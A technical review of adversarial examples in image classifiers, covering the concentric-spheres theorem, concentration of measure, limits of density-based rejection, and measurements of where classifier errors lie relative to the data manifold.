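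The remaining work is to find where the edge of the cap lies. Put the cap's centre at the pole of the first coordinate, so that the cap consists of all points with x₁ > a/√n for some number a. The squares of the n coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/n, and in high dimensions a single coordinate closely follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. The cap's share of the sphere is therefore the probability that a standard Gaussian variable Z exceeds a:

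$$\mu \approx P(Z > a), \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \Phi^{-1}(1-\mu).$$

Now take a random point outside the cap. To enter the cap, it has to raise its first coordinate from x₁ to a/√n. Both numbers are small, which means the point and the cap's edge are both near the equator, where moving towards the pole by some distance raises x₁ by almost exactly that distance. The point therefore needs to move about a/√n − x₁. Averaging over the sphere, and counting points already in the cap as zero, gives

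$$d(E) \;\lesssim\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(a-Z,0)]}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{a\,\Phi(a)+\varphi(a)}{\sqrt{n}} \;\approx\; \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. The last step is accurate when errors are rare. At μ = 50% it would give zero, while the middle expression gives 0.018 for n = 500.

Gilmer and colleagues sketch this argument in an appendix, with two slips. First, they write a = Φ⁻¹(μ), which is −2.33 for μ = 1% and would make the cap cover 99% of the sphere. The sign is right in their theorem, in the curve they plot, and in a lemma in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). In that lemma, the flat cut that leaves a fraction ρ of the sphere in the cap lies at about Φ⁻¹(1−ρ)/√d times the radius from the center, where d is the dimension. Second, the appendix multiplies the distance to the cap by √2, which has no justification near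 the equator. The plotted curve omits this factor and matches the average distances they measured from a million random points to actual caps.

For n = 500 and μ = 1%, a is 2.326 and √n is 22.36, so the average distance is at most about 0.104. On an ordinary globe, a cap with 1% of the surface reaches only 11.5 degrees from the pole, and the average point is nearly 80 degrees from the cap. In 500 dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface extends to within 6 degrees of the equator, and almost all the other points lie near the equator.

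The distance grows slowly as the error rate falls. To double the distance from 0.104 to 0.208, a classifier would have to cut its error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000, and its remaining errors would have to form a perfect cap.

Trained networks come close to this limit. Gilmer and colleagues tested the two architectures described above and a ReLU network with eight layers and 29 million parameters. They trained each architecture on five sizes of training set from four random starts, for a total of 60 networks, and measured the error rate and the average distance at several points during training. The average distance was always close to the largest that the theorem permits. A few values were slightly above it because the search had missed the nearest error.

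The comparison covers only networks with enough errors to count in a million samples, and the limit may not be tight for more accurate ones. For the ReLU network with no observed errors, the average distance is 0.18, which is what a cap covering about 3 in 100,000 of the inner sphere would give. The network's actual error rate is below 3 in 10 million with 95% confidence, about a hundredth of that. Its errors are therefore much closer than they would be if they formed a single cap of the same total size, presumably because they are scattered over many directions.

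### What a rejector can do about these errors

A density-based rejector has the best possible conditions here because the exact distribution is known. Moving a point on the inner sphere outwards by 0.01 gives it a length of 1.01. The distribution produces no points at that length, so the rejector refuses it, even though the classifier would very probably have classified it correctly. Moving the original point 0.18 along the sphere to an error leaves its length at exactly 1 and its density unchanged, so the rejector accepts it. The density rule misses moves of any size along the spheres, although it catches even the smallest radial move off them.

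This result still holds if we thicken the spheres by adding a little noise, equally strong in all directions. Rotating the data still leaves the distribution unchanged, so the density at a point depends only on its distance from the center, and moving along the sphere does not change the density.

Raising the threshold does not help. Strictly, the density is uniform only within each sphere, though Gilmer and colleagues call it uniform over the support. Each sphere carries half the probability, but the outer one has 1.3⁴⁹⁹, or about 10⁵⁷, times the area, so its density is lower by that factor. A threshold below both densities accepts every point on both spheres, including every error. A threshold between them rejects the whole outer sphere, which is half of all ordinary inputs, and one above both rejects everything.

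Premise 1 is false for these classifiers because they have adversarial inputs where the data lie, at full density. Any other score that depends only on the data distribution and ordinary distances also has the same value everywhere on a sphere, because a rotation changes neither. A rejector therefore needs information about the classifier to separate errors from correct answers.

Gilmer and colleagues conclude more broadly that there is no hope of finding a characteristic of adversarial examples that would reveal tampering. They reason that correctly classified points cover nearly the whole sphere, so a typical error also has one close by. Most errors, including those that arise by chance, are therefore "adversarial" relative to some ordinary input. This argument is convincing for characteristics of the input alone, but it doesn't exclude a rejector that checks the classifier's answer. On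 the spheres, a rejector that refuses whenever the answer conflicts with the input's length would catch every error, though anyone who had it could use it as the classifier.

How much could some other rejector achieve, if it refuses a share α of the inner sphere and may choose that share in any way it likes? The theorem gives a limit here too. The step that follows is a derivation from the theorem and does not appear in the paper. If R is the refused set, the accepted errors E \ R cover, as before, at least μ − α of the inner sphere. The theorem applies to any set of that size, so

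$$d(E\setminus R) \;\lesssim\; \frac{\Phi^{-1}\big(1-(\mu-\alpha)\big)}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\text{for } \alpha<\mu .$$

For n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the limits are:

| Share of the inner sphere refused (α) | Accepted errors, at least | Average distance to the nearest accepted error, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.104 |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.115 |
| 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.138 |
| 0.99% | 0.01% | 0.166 |
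| 1% or more | none | no limit |

Suppose a rejector refuses half a per cent of the inner sphere, and every point it refuses is misclassified. This is the best it could do at that rate, and it removes half of all the errors. The average distance an attacker must move to reach the nearest accepted error rises only from 0.104 to at most 0.115. If the rejector instead refused 99 out of every 100 errors and no correctly classified points, the error rate on accepted inputs would fall about a hundredfold, but the average distance would be at most 0.166, or about 60% more than without rejection.

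In the last row of the table, α has reached μ, so the rejector can refuse enough inputs to cover every error, and the theorem gives no limit. Designers commonly tolerate refusing 1% to 5% of ordinary inputs, and many classifiers have error rates below that. For the ReLU network with no observed errors, refusing one input in a million could in principle be enough. Abstention can therefore still be useful under the theorem, but a rejector has to find nearly all the errors to make much difference to an attacker, and on the spheres the density contains no information about where they are. The limit also depends on α for each sphere separately, because a rejector that refuses 0.5% of all inputs might take them all from the inner sphere and so refuse 1% of the inputs there.

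### Replies: the errors are avoidable

The theorem is about classifiers that make errors, since a perfect classifier has no errors for a point to be close to. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, misread the spheres paper as showing that adversarial examples exist "even for an optimal classifier", although they note that later theorems about error regions apply only to imperfect classifiers.

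An optimal classifier for the spheres compares an input's length with 1.15. As Głuch and Urbanke (2019) point out in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, no perturbation smaller than 0.15 can make it fail. No classifier can withstand much more, since a point on the inner sphere and the nearest point on the outer one are 0.3 apart, and perturbations of 0.15 can move both to the same midpoint.

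The rule doesn't have to be written by hand, since the quadratic network learned a perfect boundary when it had enough data. Gilmer and colleagues accept this and conclude that defending against small perturbations on this dataset means reducing the error rate. Their result therefore gives little reason to despair about robustness and much more reason not to rely on density-based rejection, because the remedy is a better classifier, and once that classifier is perfect on the spheres, no errors remain in the support to reject.

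*Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion using symmetry. If a model's structure guarantees the same answer for an input and all its rotations, one training point from each sphere is enough, because rotating that point produces every other point on its sphere. Such a model makes no errors on the spheres, and any adversarial examples must lie where the density is low, as premise 1 requires. But this approach requires knowing the symmetry in advance. The paper concedes that it is very hard to identify which transformations leave the distribution of real data unchanged, and that a model that misses some of them may reject ordinary inputs.

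*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) uses the distances between training points instead of building in the symmetry. In high dimensions, two inner points are usually about 1.41 apart, an inner and an outer point about 1.64, and two outer points about 1.84. Joining every pair of points less than 1.49 apart gives a graph in which the inner points form one connected cluster and each outer point stands alone. To classify a new input, the method adds it to the graph, where an inner point joins the cluster and an outer point joins nothing.

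The method uses the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records which points are joined. Its lowest eigenvectors are constant on each connected piece, so they assign one value to the whole inner sphere and another to the outer sphere. A simple classifier trained on these values separates the two. Garg and colleagues prove that a perturbation of up to (R − 1)/8, or 0.0375, changes the value for only a tiny fraction of points, and that this fraction shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. They contrast this with the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training point and fails on the outer sphere because outer points are generally closer to inner training points than to each other.

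This shows that a robust classifier can come from a modest amount of data, but the guarantee is limited. Its radius of 0.0375 is a quarter of the largest possible, 0.15, and well below the 0.18 that a typical point had to move along the sphere to reach an error of the ReLU network, although the guarantee covers moves in every direction. The proof also requires every pair of inner training points to be less than 1.45 apart. At n = 500, roughly one pair in nine breaks this condition, so the theorem does not establish that the method works there, though it may well. With 1,000 training points on each sphere, the condition becomes likely to hold only at around 10,000 dimensions.

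In a later experiment, Chetan and Kwatra (2022), in *Distance Learner*, trained a network to predict an input's distance from each of the two surfaces, using extra training points at known distances from the data. The network chooses the nearer surface and can refuse an input if its predicted distance from both exceeds a threshold, 0.14 in this test. Their spheres had only 50 dimensions inside a 500-dimensional space, which they consider closer to real images. An ordinary classifier again made no errors on test data, and the attack again found adversarial examples for it. The distance network withstood attacks much better than that classifier and about as well as an adversarially trained one.

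Refusal probably contributed little to this result. On a second dataset, two intertwined spirals, Chetan and Kwatra turned refusal off and chose the nearer surface, and the distance network still matched adversarial training. Learning distances seems to have improved the decision boundary itself. Their spheres are also a milder test of the theorem, which depends on the dimension of the sphere, not of the space around it. On a 50-dimensional sphere, a 1% error rate allows an average distance along the sphere of about 0.33 to the nearest error, three times as far as in the original experiment.

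## Whether the spheres result carries over to real data

The theorem that errors lie close to typical points on the spheres relies on concentration of measure, a geometric property that the uniform distribution on a sphere shares with many other distributions. If the distribution of photographs has this property too, classifiers of photographs must also have errors close to typical photographs that a density test would accept.

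### Concentration of measure

In a concentrated distribution, almost everything lies close to every set that holds half of the probability. To make this exact, write A_b for all points within distance b of a set A. The concentration function

$$\kappa(b) = 1 - \inf\{\mu(A_b) : \mu(A) \ge \tfrac12\}$$

is the largest share of the distribution that can lie farther than b from such a set. The distribution is concentrated if κ(b) is tiny even when b is short compared with the typical distance between two points.

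Points with 3,072 independent standard Gaussian coordinates have a typical length of √3,072, or about 55. Those with a negative first coordinate make up half of the distribution, and 99% of all points lie within 2.33 of that half. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains in plain terms, no other set containing half of the distribution has a smaller share of points within a given distance of it. So κ(2.33) is 1%, and 2.33 is only 4% of the typical length.

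A classifier's error set E usually has a probability much smaller than half. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) show in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that if μ(E) exceeds κ(b), more than half of all inputs still lie within b of an error. Suppose instead that the set S of inputs farther than b from every error held at least half of the probability. Then all but κ(b) of the distribution would lie within b of S. The remainder would be too small to contain all of E, so some error would lie within b of a point in S, which contradicts the definition of S.

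A second step extends this from half of the inputs to nearly all. The inputs within b of an error hold more than half of the probability, so increasing the distance by b₂ covers all but κ(b₂) of the distribution. In the Gaussian example with a 1% error rate, half of the inputs lie within about 2.33 of an error and 99% lie within about 4.65, or 8% of the typical length.

Without concentration, a small error rate doesn't imply that most inputs are near an error. Suppose the data form 100 tight, equally common clusters that lie far apart, and a classifier gets one whole cluster wrong. Its error rate is 1%, but the other 99% of inputs are as far from an error as their clusters are from the misclassified one.

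### Where the guaranteed errors lie

Mathematicians have proved concentration for many families of distributions. In a normal Lévy family, scaled so that typical distances stay near 1 as the dimension n grows, κ(b) is at most k₁ exp(−k₂b²n) for some constants k₁ and k₂. Mahloujifar and colleagues list spheres, Gaussians, and the uniform distributions on the cube and the ball among the examples. For all of them, at least half of the inputs have an error within any distance b that satisfies

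$$b > \sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(k_1/\mu(E)\big)}{k_2\,n}}.$$

These errors lie on the data distribution. The part of E inside the support has the same probability as E, so the argument applies to that part alone. It also applies to errors that a rejector accepts, because the results hold for any undesired event, including "the classifier errs and the rejector accepts". If the false rejection rate α is below μ(E), the bound holds with μ(E) − α in place of μ(E). With Gaussian data and a 5% error rate, rejecting 1% of inputs raises the upper bound on the median distance to an accepted error from 1.64 to 1.75.

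The list also includes any distribution with independent coordinates, if distance means the number of coordinates changed. An attacker then needs to change only on the order of √n of the n coordinates. But an image with independent pixels looks like static, so this example is weak evidence about photographs.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, come closer to photographs by assuming that a smooth generator produces the data. Their generator g turns a code of d independent standard Gaussian numbers into an image. In the simplest case, codes a distance t apart give images at most Lt apart, for some constant L. Let r(x) be the distance from an image x to the nearest generated image that the classifier labels differently. If no label covers more than half of the generated images, then

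$$P\big(r(x)\le\eta\big) \;\ge\; 1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}.$$

The right-hand side is 83% at η = 2L. If the code has 100 numbers, L = 1, and images are scaled to the same typical length as codes, this η is about a fifth of an image's length.

The nearby image comes from the generator, so it lies on the distribution that the generator defines. It need not be an error, because the bound also includes correct changes of answer at the true boundary between classes. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that the proof extends to true errors. If the error rate is μ(E), applying the Gaussian inequality to the codes of misclassified images shows that a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ(E)) + η/L) of all images lies within η of an error. For a 1% error rate, at least half of the images lie within 2.33L of an error on the distribution.

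This conclusion depends on an exact generator. Fawzi and colleagues also treat a generator that only approximates the data, but in that case they bound the distance to any image that changes the classifier's answer, whether or not it could occur in real data, so a density test might reject that image.

They also show how to remove many off-distribution examples without rejecting any inputs. Their method replaces each input with the nearest image that the generator can produce, then classifies that image. An attacker who starts from a generated image must then move at least half the distance to the nearest generated image that gets a different label. Finding the nearest generated image exactly may be hard, but the result means that only errors on the distribution set a limit on robustness that changing the classifier elsewhere cannot raise by more than a constant factor.

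Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, need no generator. They assume that each class has a bounded density on the cube [0,1]ⁿ, which contains every possible image with n pixel values. Let U be the largest density of a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random member of that class is either misclassified or within ε of an input with a different label, with probability at least

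$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

Their paper has 2π in the exponent, but the general form of their lemma gives π, as does the restatement by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues.

The theorem guarantees an adversarial example in the cube, but not necessarily on the data distribution. The example may be an image that no camera would produce, which density-based rejection should catch. Shafahi and colleagues note that a classifier could escape the theorem by answering "don't know" on some inputs, because the region it labels might then be very small. The theorem therefore does not undermine premise 1.

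Its assumption is also much stronger than it looks. For images with 3,072 values and ε = 10, the bound is informative only if U is below about 10¹³⁸. A class spread evenly over just 90% of each value's range already exceeds that limit, with a density of 0.9⁻³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴¹. An ε of 10 is also a large change, equivalent to shifting every value by 18% of its full range.

### Handwritten digits leave room for distant errors

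Gilmer and colleagues checked whether anything like their theorem could hold for MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They looked for an error set that covers 1% of the digits but lies as far as possible from the rest. On a sphere, no such set can be far away. If they could construct a distant error set for MNIST, no theorem based on the error rate alone could guarantee that errors lie close to the other digits.

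Data on a sphere vary equally in every direction, but about 100 directions account for most of the variance in MNIST. They cut the space with a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of greatest variance, placed so that 1% of the training digits lay beyond it. On test digits, this error set had μ = 0.01 and an average distance of d = 6.59. A similar cut along a direction of low variance gave μ = 0.0001 and d = 0.084, so an error set a hundred times smaller was almost 80 times closer.

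An ordinary convolutional network trained for the paper had μ = 0.007 and d = 1.3. Its error rate was slightly lower than that of the constructed set, but its errors were five times closer. The geometry of the digits does not explain this short distance, since it permits a distance of 6.59 at a similar error rate. An adversarially trained network from other researchers had μ = 0.014 and d = 5.0, although the true distance is probably somewhat smaller. Adversarial training had moved the errors much farther away without lowering the error rate. On the spheres, this is impossible for networks already near the limit.

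No known classifier has the constructed set as its error set. The set also includes every pixel pattern beyond the boundary, most of which are not digits. If only real digits counted as errors, the average distance would be at least as large, which makes the objection stronger.

### Measuring how concentrated images are

A single flat cut may not be the best arrangement of errors. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) search for the set that meets a required error rate and contains the fewest images when expanded by a given perturbation budget. They restrict the search to simple shapes so that results on training images carry over to new ones, and they prove that the estimate converges to the true value as the numbers of shapes and images grow together.

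For budgets that limit the change to each pixel, they rank the training images by distance to their 50th nearest neighbour and group the densest ones into clusters. They then enclose each cluster in a box and count everything outside the boxes as an error. For budgets that limit the overall length of the change, they build the error set from balls instead. The table compares these hypothetical error sets with networks that other researchers trained for robustness.

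| Data and budget | Trained network: error rate | Trained network: successfully attacked | Constructed set: error rate | Constructed set: within budget of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 per pixel | 1.20% | 10.70% | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| MNIST, overall length 1.5 | 1.00% | 20.00% | 1.08% | 2.12% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 12.70% | 52.96% | 14.22% | 29.21% |

In the first row, the trained network is close to the best the search found. On CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded on 53% of images, but with the constructed error set, only 29% are within reach of an error. Concentration cannot account for the remaining 24 percentage points. The trained networks date from 2018 and 2019, and later ones are considerably more robust, so the gap is smaller today. But the 29% is an upper estimate of the share of images that concentration makes unavoidably vulnerable, because a different arrangement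 of errors might put fewer images at risk.

The boxes enclose the dense clusters, so the hypothetical errors all lie where images are sparse, which is roughly where a density rule rejects inputs. The most robust arrangement of errors that the search found therefore also favours density-based rejection. With a smaller error set, of 5.94%, the share of CIFAR-10 images within the same budget of an error was 18.13%. A rejector that removed enough errors could thus usefully lower the share of images that geometry puts at risk. However, trained classifiers may not make their errors in sparse regions, and the search does not show that they do.

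Fawzi and colleagues found a similar gap using image generators. For a CIFAR-10 generator with 100-number codes, their theorem implies that a quarter of the images can change label with a perturbation of at most 10% of the image's length. For three trained networks, the measured distance was between 0.5% and 0.8%, even though the attack had to stay within the generated images. On photographs of house numbers, the bound was 36% and the measurements were about 3%. Part of this gap comes from a cautious estimate of the generator's smoothness. When perturbations were measured in the codes, where smoothness plays no role, the networks were 2.4 to 6.4 times less robust than the bound permits.

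### Data confined to small volumes

The measurements suggest that robust image classifiers could exist. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) derive a condition that the data must meet for such a classifier to exist. They scale the n-dimensional inputs to lie in a ball of radius 1. If a classifier withstands every perturbation of size up to ε on all but a fraction δ of the data, then at least one class has at least a fraction 1 − δ of its data in a set of volume at most C exp(−nε), where C is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class.

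High-dimensional regions have almost all their volume near the edge. An input that withstands perturbations of size ε must lie at least ε from the edge of its region. By the Brunn–Minkowski theorem, which bounds how volumes change when sets grow or shrink, removing a layer of thickness ε leaves at most a fraction (1 − ε)ⁿ of the volume. With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, this fraction is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. People classify photographs robustly, so Pal and colleagues infer that natural images probably occupy such small volumes.

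They call these distributions "concentrated", which is a different property from concentration of measure. Later papers use the less confusing term "localised". Localisation alone does not make a robust classifier possible, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if each class k has a set S_k holding at least 1 − δ of the class's probability, and at most γ of that probability lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier that extends each set by ε, and handles the overlaps carefully, then fails on at most δ + γ of the data.

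Their example on a sphere shows how this avoids the earlier theorems. Class 1 lies within 0.1 of a fixed point P, with a density that rises without limit towards P, and class 2 covers the rest of the sphere evenly. The sphere version of the bound by Shafahi and colleagues depends on the largest density, which is infinite here, so it guarantees nothing. A flat cut at distance 0.1 from P separates the classes. Class 1 points are equally likely to be at any distance from P between 0 and 0.1, so 90% of them stay on the same side of the cut under any perturbation smaller than 0.01.

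But the same example gives little reassurance about a classifier that makes errors. Any two members of class 1 are at most 0.2 apart, so if a classifier gets even one of them wrong, every other member has an error on the distribution within 0.2. A small volume does not always mean a small diameter, since a thin sheet can extend a long way. Still, localisation shows that good classifiers can exist, but not that the errors of an imperfect one lie off the data.

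Nobody has verified the full separation condition for photographs. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, note that the small sets are implicit in the theorem and their parameters are hard to estimate. They derive checkable conditions for the case where each class follows a Gaussian distribution with known mean and covariance. For photographs, they first apply a pretrained encoder and require its outputs, not the pixels, to roughly follow a mixture of such Gaussians. This gives a practical way to certify some classifiers but does not establish how the images themselves are distributed.

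Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested localisation more directly by shrinking high-resolution images to several sizes, which changes the dimension but not the subject matter. They found that the classes occupied an exponentially smaller share of the space as resolution rose, so the assumptions behind most concentration theorems do not hold for these images. Even so, adversarial examples became easier to construct at higher resolution across many kinds of network, as the theorems predict.

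An earlier experiment points to training as one possible cause. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling the width and height exactly doubles the perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier. The norm of each image also doubles, so the enlarged problem is no harder relative to the size of an image. Ordinary networks still became far easier to fool, while adversarially trained ones followed the predicted scaling.

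The architecture of the networks may also matter. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that a single gradient step, typically about 1/√n of the input's length, usually flips the answer of a convolutional network with random weights. Their theorem holds for any fixed input with bounded values, so it doesn't depend on the data distribution. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) derives a related result from the geometry of rotations. Both results are for untrained networks, so they don't establish what happens after training. They show, however, that small perturbations can change a network's answer for reasons unrelated to how the data are spread, and there is no particular reason to expect such perturbations to stay on the data distribution.

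### What is proved for images

The theorems show that premise 1 does not hold in general. If the data are concentrated and a classifier's error rate is noticeably higher than the false rejection rate, most inputs lie close to a misclassified input that the rejector accepts, even when the rejector uses the exact density. A designer therefore cannot assume that an input has low density just because it is adversarial.

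No theorem yet shows that errors on the distribution must be close for photographs. The result for smooth generators would show this if natural images had an exact and sufficiently smooth generator with many independent numbers in its code. Fawzi and colleagues argue that if fooling people takes large perturbations, then natural images have no such generator. The evidence from MNIST and CIFAR-10 also suggests that trained networks have more nearby errors than geometry forces them to have.

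None of this makes premise 1 true for the classifiers in use. Their test errors lie inside the support of the data distribution, whether or not a better classifier exists. Classifiers can differ in how close those errors are to typical photographs and in whether the small perturbations that attackers find stay on the distribution, so both have to be measured for each classifier.

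## Where the adversarial examples of image classifiers lie

Gilmer and colleagues confined their attack on the spheres to the data distribution, so it could only find errors there. An ordinary attack on an image classifier may change any pixel, and the result need not be an image the data distribution could produce. Researchers need a data manifold to measure where these adversarial examples lie. Two groups built image datasets from a generating process they knew exactly. Others approximated the manifold of real images, with less certain results.

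### Letters on a known manifold

Stutz and colleagues made a dataset called FONTS from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. A program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter at random and renders it at 28 × 28 pixels. Six numbers control the transformation, so the possible images of one letter in one typeface form a six-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional space of pixel values.

They attacked classifiers with a budget of 0.3 per pixel and measured how far each adversarial example x̃ was from this surface. To do this, they kept the letter and typeface fixed and searched for the transformation whose image π(x̃) was closest to x̃. Across 4,377 adversarial examples, the closest image was almost always the original test image x, so

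$$\|\tilde{x}-\pi(\tilde{x})\|_2 \approx \|\tilde{x}-x\|_2 .$$

The perturbation therefore leaves the manifold at almost a right angle. If part of it had run along the manifold, a slightly shifted or rotated letter would have been closer to x̃ than the original.

EMNIST is a collection of real handwritten characters, so the process that generates its images is unknown. Stutz and colleagues therefore approximated the manifold near each test image by a flat 50-dimensional space built from the adversarial example's nearest neighbours in the data. For 3,837 adversarial examples, the distance to this space again matched the length of the perturbation.

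The right angle is little evidence that attacks are biased toward leaving the manifold, because a random direction is also almost perpendicular to a surface of few dimensions. On average, any given k of n dimensions contain a fraction k/n of a random perturbation's squared length. That fraction is under 1% for FONTS and 6.4% for EMNIST, where a random perturbation would end up 97% of its length away from the flat space. But premise 1 requires only that adversarial examples be off the manifold, whatever the reason.

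Stutz and colleagues also give a reason to expect attacks that follow the gradient of the classifier's loss to leave the manifold at right angles. If the loss is constant on the manifold near x, as it roughly is when the classifier is correct and confident there, the gradient has no component along the manifold. This argument assumes that the classifier makes no errors on the manifold near x, which is what premise 1 needs to establish.

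This measurement cannot serve as a detector because it relies on information about the original image that a rejector does not have. On FONTS it uses the original image's letter and typeface, and on EMNIST it starts from the original image itself.

### Errors that a latent-space search finds

Ordinary attacks may leave the manifold because doing so is easier, even if the classifier also makes errors on it. Stutz and colleagues looked for these on-manifold errors with their latent-space search, which changes an image's code instead of its pixels. On FONTS, the rendering program turns codes into images, so every image the search can reach is in the support. On the other datasets, a trained generator turns codes into images.

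The search found on-manifold adversarial examples on every dataset, although they were much harder to obtain than ordinary ones. The changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail from a handwritten 8 or the collar from a pullover in Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images.

To see how these errors relate to accuracy, Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks for each size. On FONTS and EMNIST, the latent-space search succeeded less often as test error fell. The relation was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where they say the generator's images were not close enough to real errors. The success rate of ordinary pixel attacks hardly changed as test error fell, except for classifiers with adversarial training. More data therefore reduces errors on the manifold but has little effect on errors off it.

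Training on the images the search found also raised accuracy on ordinary test images. The gain was largest on FONTS when there were few training images, and it disappeared on Fashion-MNIST. This is expected if on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary test errors and the training only helps when the generator is accurate.

### Curves with a computable label

Stutz and colleagues gave each class its own generator, which kept the boundary between classes out of their search. In *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022), Kindermans and Staats designed Squiggles, a dataset that includes this boundary. Each image shows a curve, and the task is to say whether the curve crosses itself. A code of 1,200 numbers determines the curve. A program computes 100 points along it, draws them at 60 × 60 pixels, and checks for crossings. Both classes share one continuous space of codes, and the program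 recomputes the true label after every attack in that space.

Kindermans and Staats trained a standard network, ResNet-34, on 66,355,200 images without repeating any. The same network trained on about 33,000 images reached only 89.35% accuracy. They tested the fully trained network on 98,304 new images.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.75% |
| Latent-space search, most effective of nine sizes | 94.8% |
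| Pixel attack of length 0.15 | 12.86% |
| Pixel attack of length 0.15, on a network trained with pixel noise | 92.84% |

A perturbation of length 0.15 spread over 3,600 pixels changes a typical pixel by 0.0025. Perturbations of this size made the network misclassify 87% of images, while the search on the manifold raised the error rate only from 1.25% to 5.2%.

The true worst-case accuracy on the manifold is probably below 94.8%. A larger latent budget includes every image that a smaller one allows, so worst-case accuracy cannot rise with the budget, but the measured accuracy rose once the budget exceeded 0.075. The search pushes the code towards the wrong answer without holding the true label fixed, and large moves often changed the label or made the curve easier to read. Holding the label fixed and keeping the best attack for each image across all nine budgets could only lower the measured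 accuracy.

The errors on the manifold were mostly hard cases. Kindermans and Staats estimated how far each curve was from the true class boundary by finding the smallest change to its code that altered the computed label. Only 6% of ordinary curves were within 0.01875 of the boundary, compared with 53% of misclassified ones. Errors from the latent-space search were also closer to the boundary than ordinary curves, but not as close as plain test errors. Pixel attacks showed no such pattern and worked on almost any image, including curves with an obvious crossing.

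If the network fails because pixel attacks leave the manifold, then training it on a thicker manifold should help. Kindermans and Staats added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.08 to every pixel of the training images. The noise has a typical length of 4.8, 32 times that of the attack. Accuracy under the pixel attack rose to 92.84%, and most of the remaining errors were close to the true class boundary.

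The remedy is harder to apply in more dimensions. At 120 × 120 pixels, the noise-trained network's accuracy fell to 88.52% under an attack with the same change per pixel. Kindermans and Staats also note that similar training had helped much less on photographs, where labels are less clean and data are scarcer.

### Room to leave the manifold

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, use codimension to explain why it is easy to leave the manifold. Codimension is the dimension of the input space minus that of the manifold. A sphere in 500 dimensions has codimension 1, so nearly all of a random perturbation runs along the sphere, and it is unsurprising that errors were found on it. If photographs formed a 20-dimensional manifold in the space of 3,072 pixel values, its codimension would be 3,052, and nearly all of a random perturbation would lead off it.

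A classifier that withstands every perturbation of length up to ε must be correct at every point within ε of the manifold. These points form a tube with the full dimension of the input space, while the training data lie only on the manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell consider an idealised form of adversarial training that guarantees correct answers only within ε of each training point, and ask how much of the tube it covers.

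A grid of training points on a flat two-dimensional sheet can be just fine enough for the balls of radius ε around the points to cover the whole sheet. By their formula, these balls fill at most a fraction π/d of the tube, which is the set of all points within ε of the sheet, where d is the dimension of the input space. In 3,072 dimensions, that bound is 0.1%, and for a flat ten-dimensional sheet it is about 4 parts in a trillion. The balls miss most of the tube because, in high dimensions, nearly all of its volume is close to its outer edge, and a ball reaches that edge only directly above its own training point.

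This shows how much room there is for errors off the manifold, but a classifier need not make them. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier can be correct throughout the tube with far less data than the idealised adversarial training. For two parallel flat sheets of dimension k, the adversarial training needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points. The nearest-neighbour rule extends its answers sensibly away from the data, which neural networks evidently fail to do.

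*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* proposes a reason. In its simplified picture, all images lie on a horizontal sheet halfway up a cube, with two classes arranged like the squares of a chessboard. In small experiments of this kind, the trained network's decision boundary ran close to the whole sheet, dipping slightly below one class and rising slightly above the other, rather than forming vertical walls between the squares, as one might expect. An attacker can therefore cross the boundary by moving an image a short distance straight up or down.

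According to this model, training first pulls the boundary towards the manifold ("clinging") and then bends it around the training examples ("dimpling"). On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. This fits the model, but boundaries of other shapes could produce the same pattern.

The paper also measures the direction of adversarial perturbations relative to the manifold. It approximates the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs it, and divides the length of a perturbation by the length of its part along the manifold. A larger ratio means that the perturbation is closer to perpendicular to the manifold. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the autoencoders covered only two classes.

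| Dataset | Dimension of learned manifold, of input space | Ratio for random directions | Ratio for adversarial perturbations | Distance to an error along the manifold, relative to unrestricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 7.0 | 3.68 | 3.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 4.9 | 5.59 | 6.23 |
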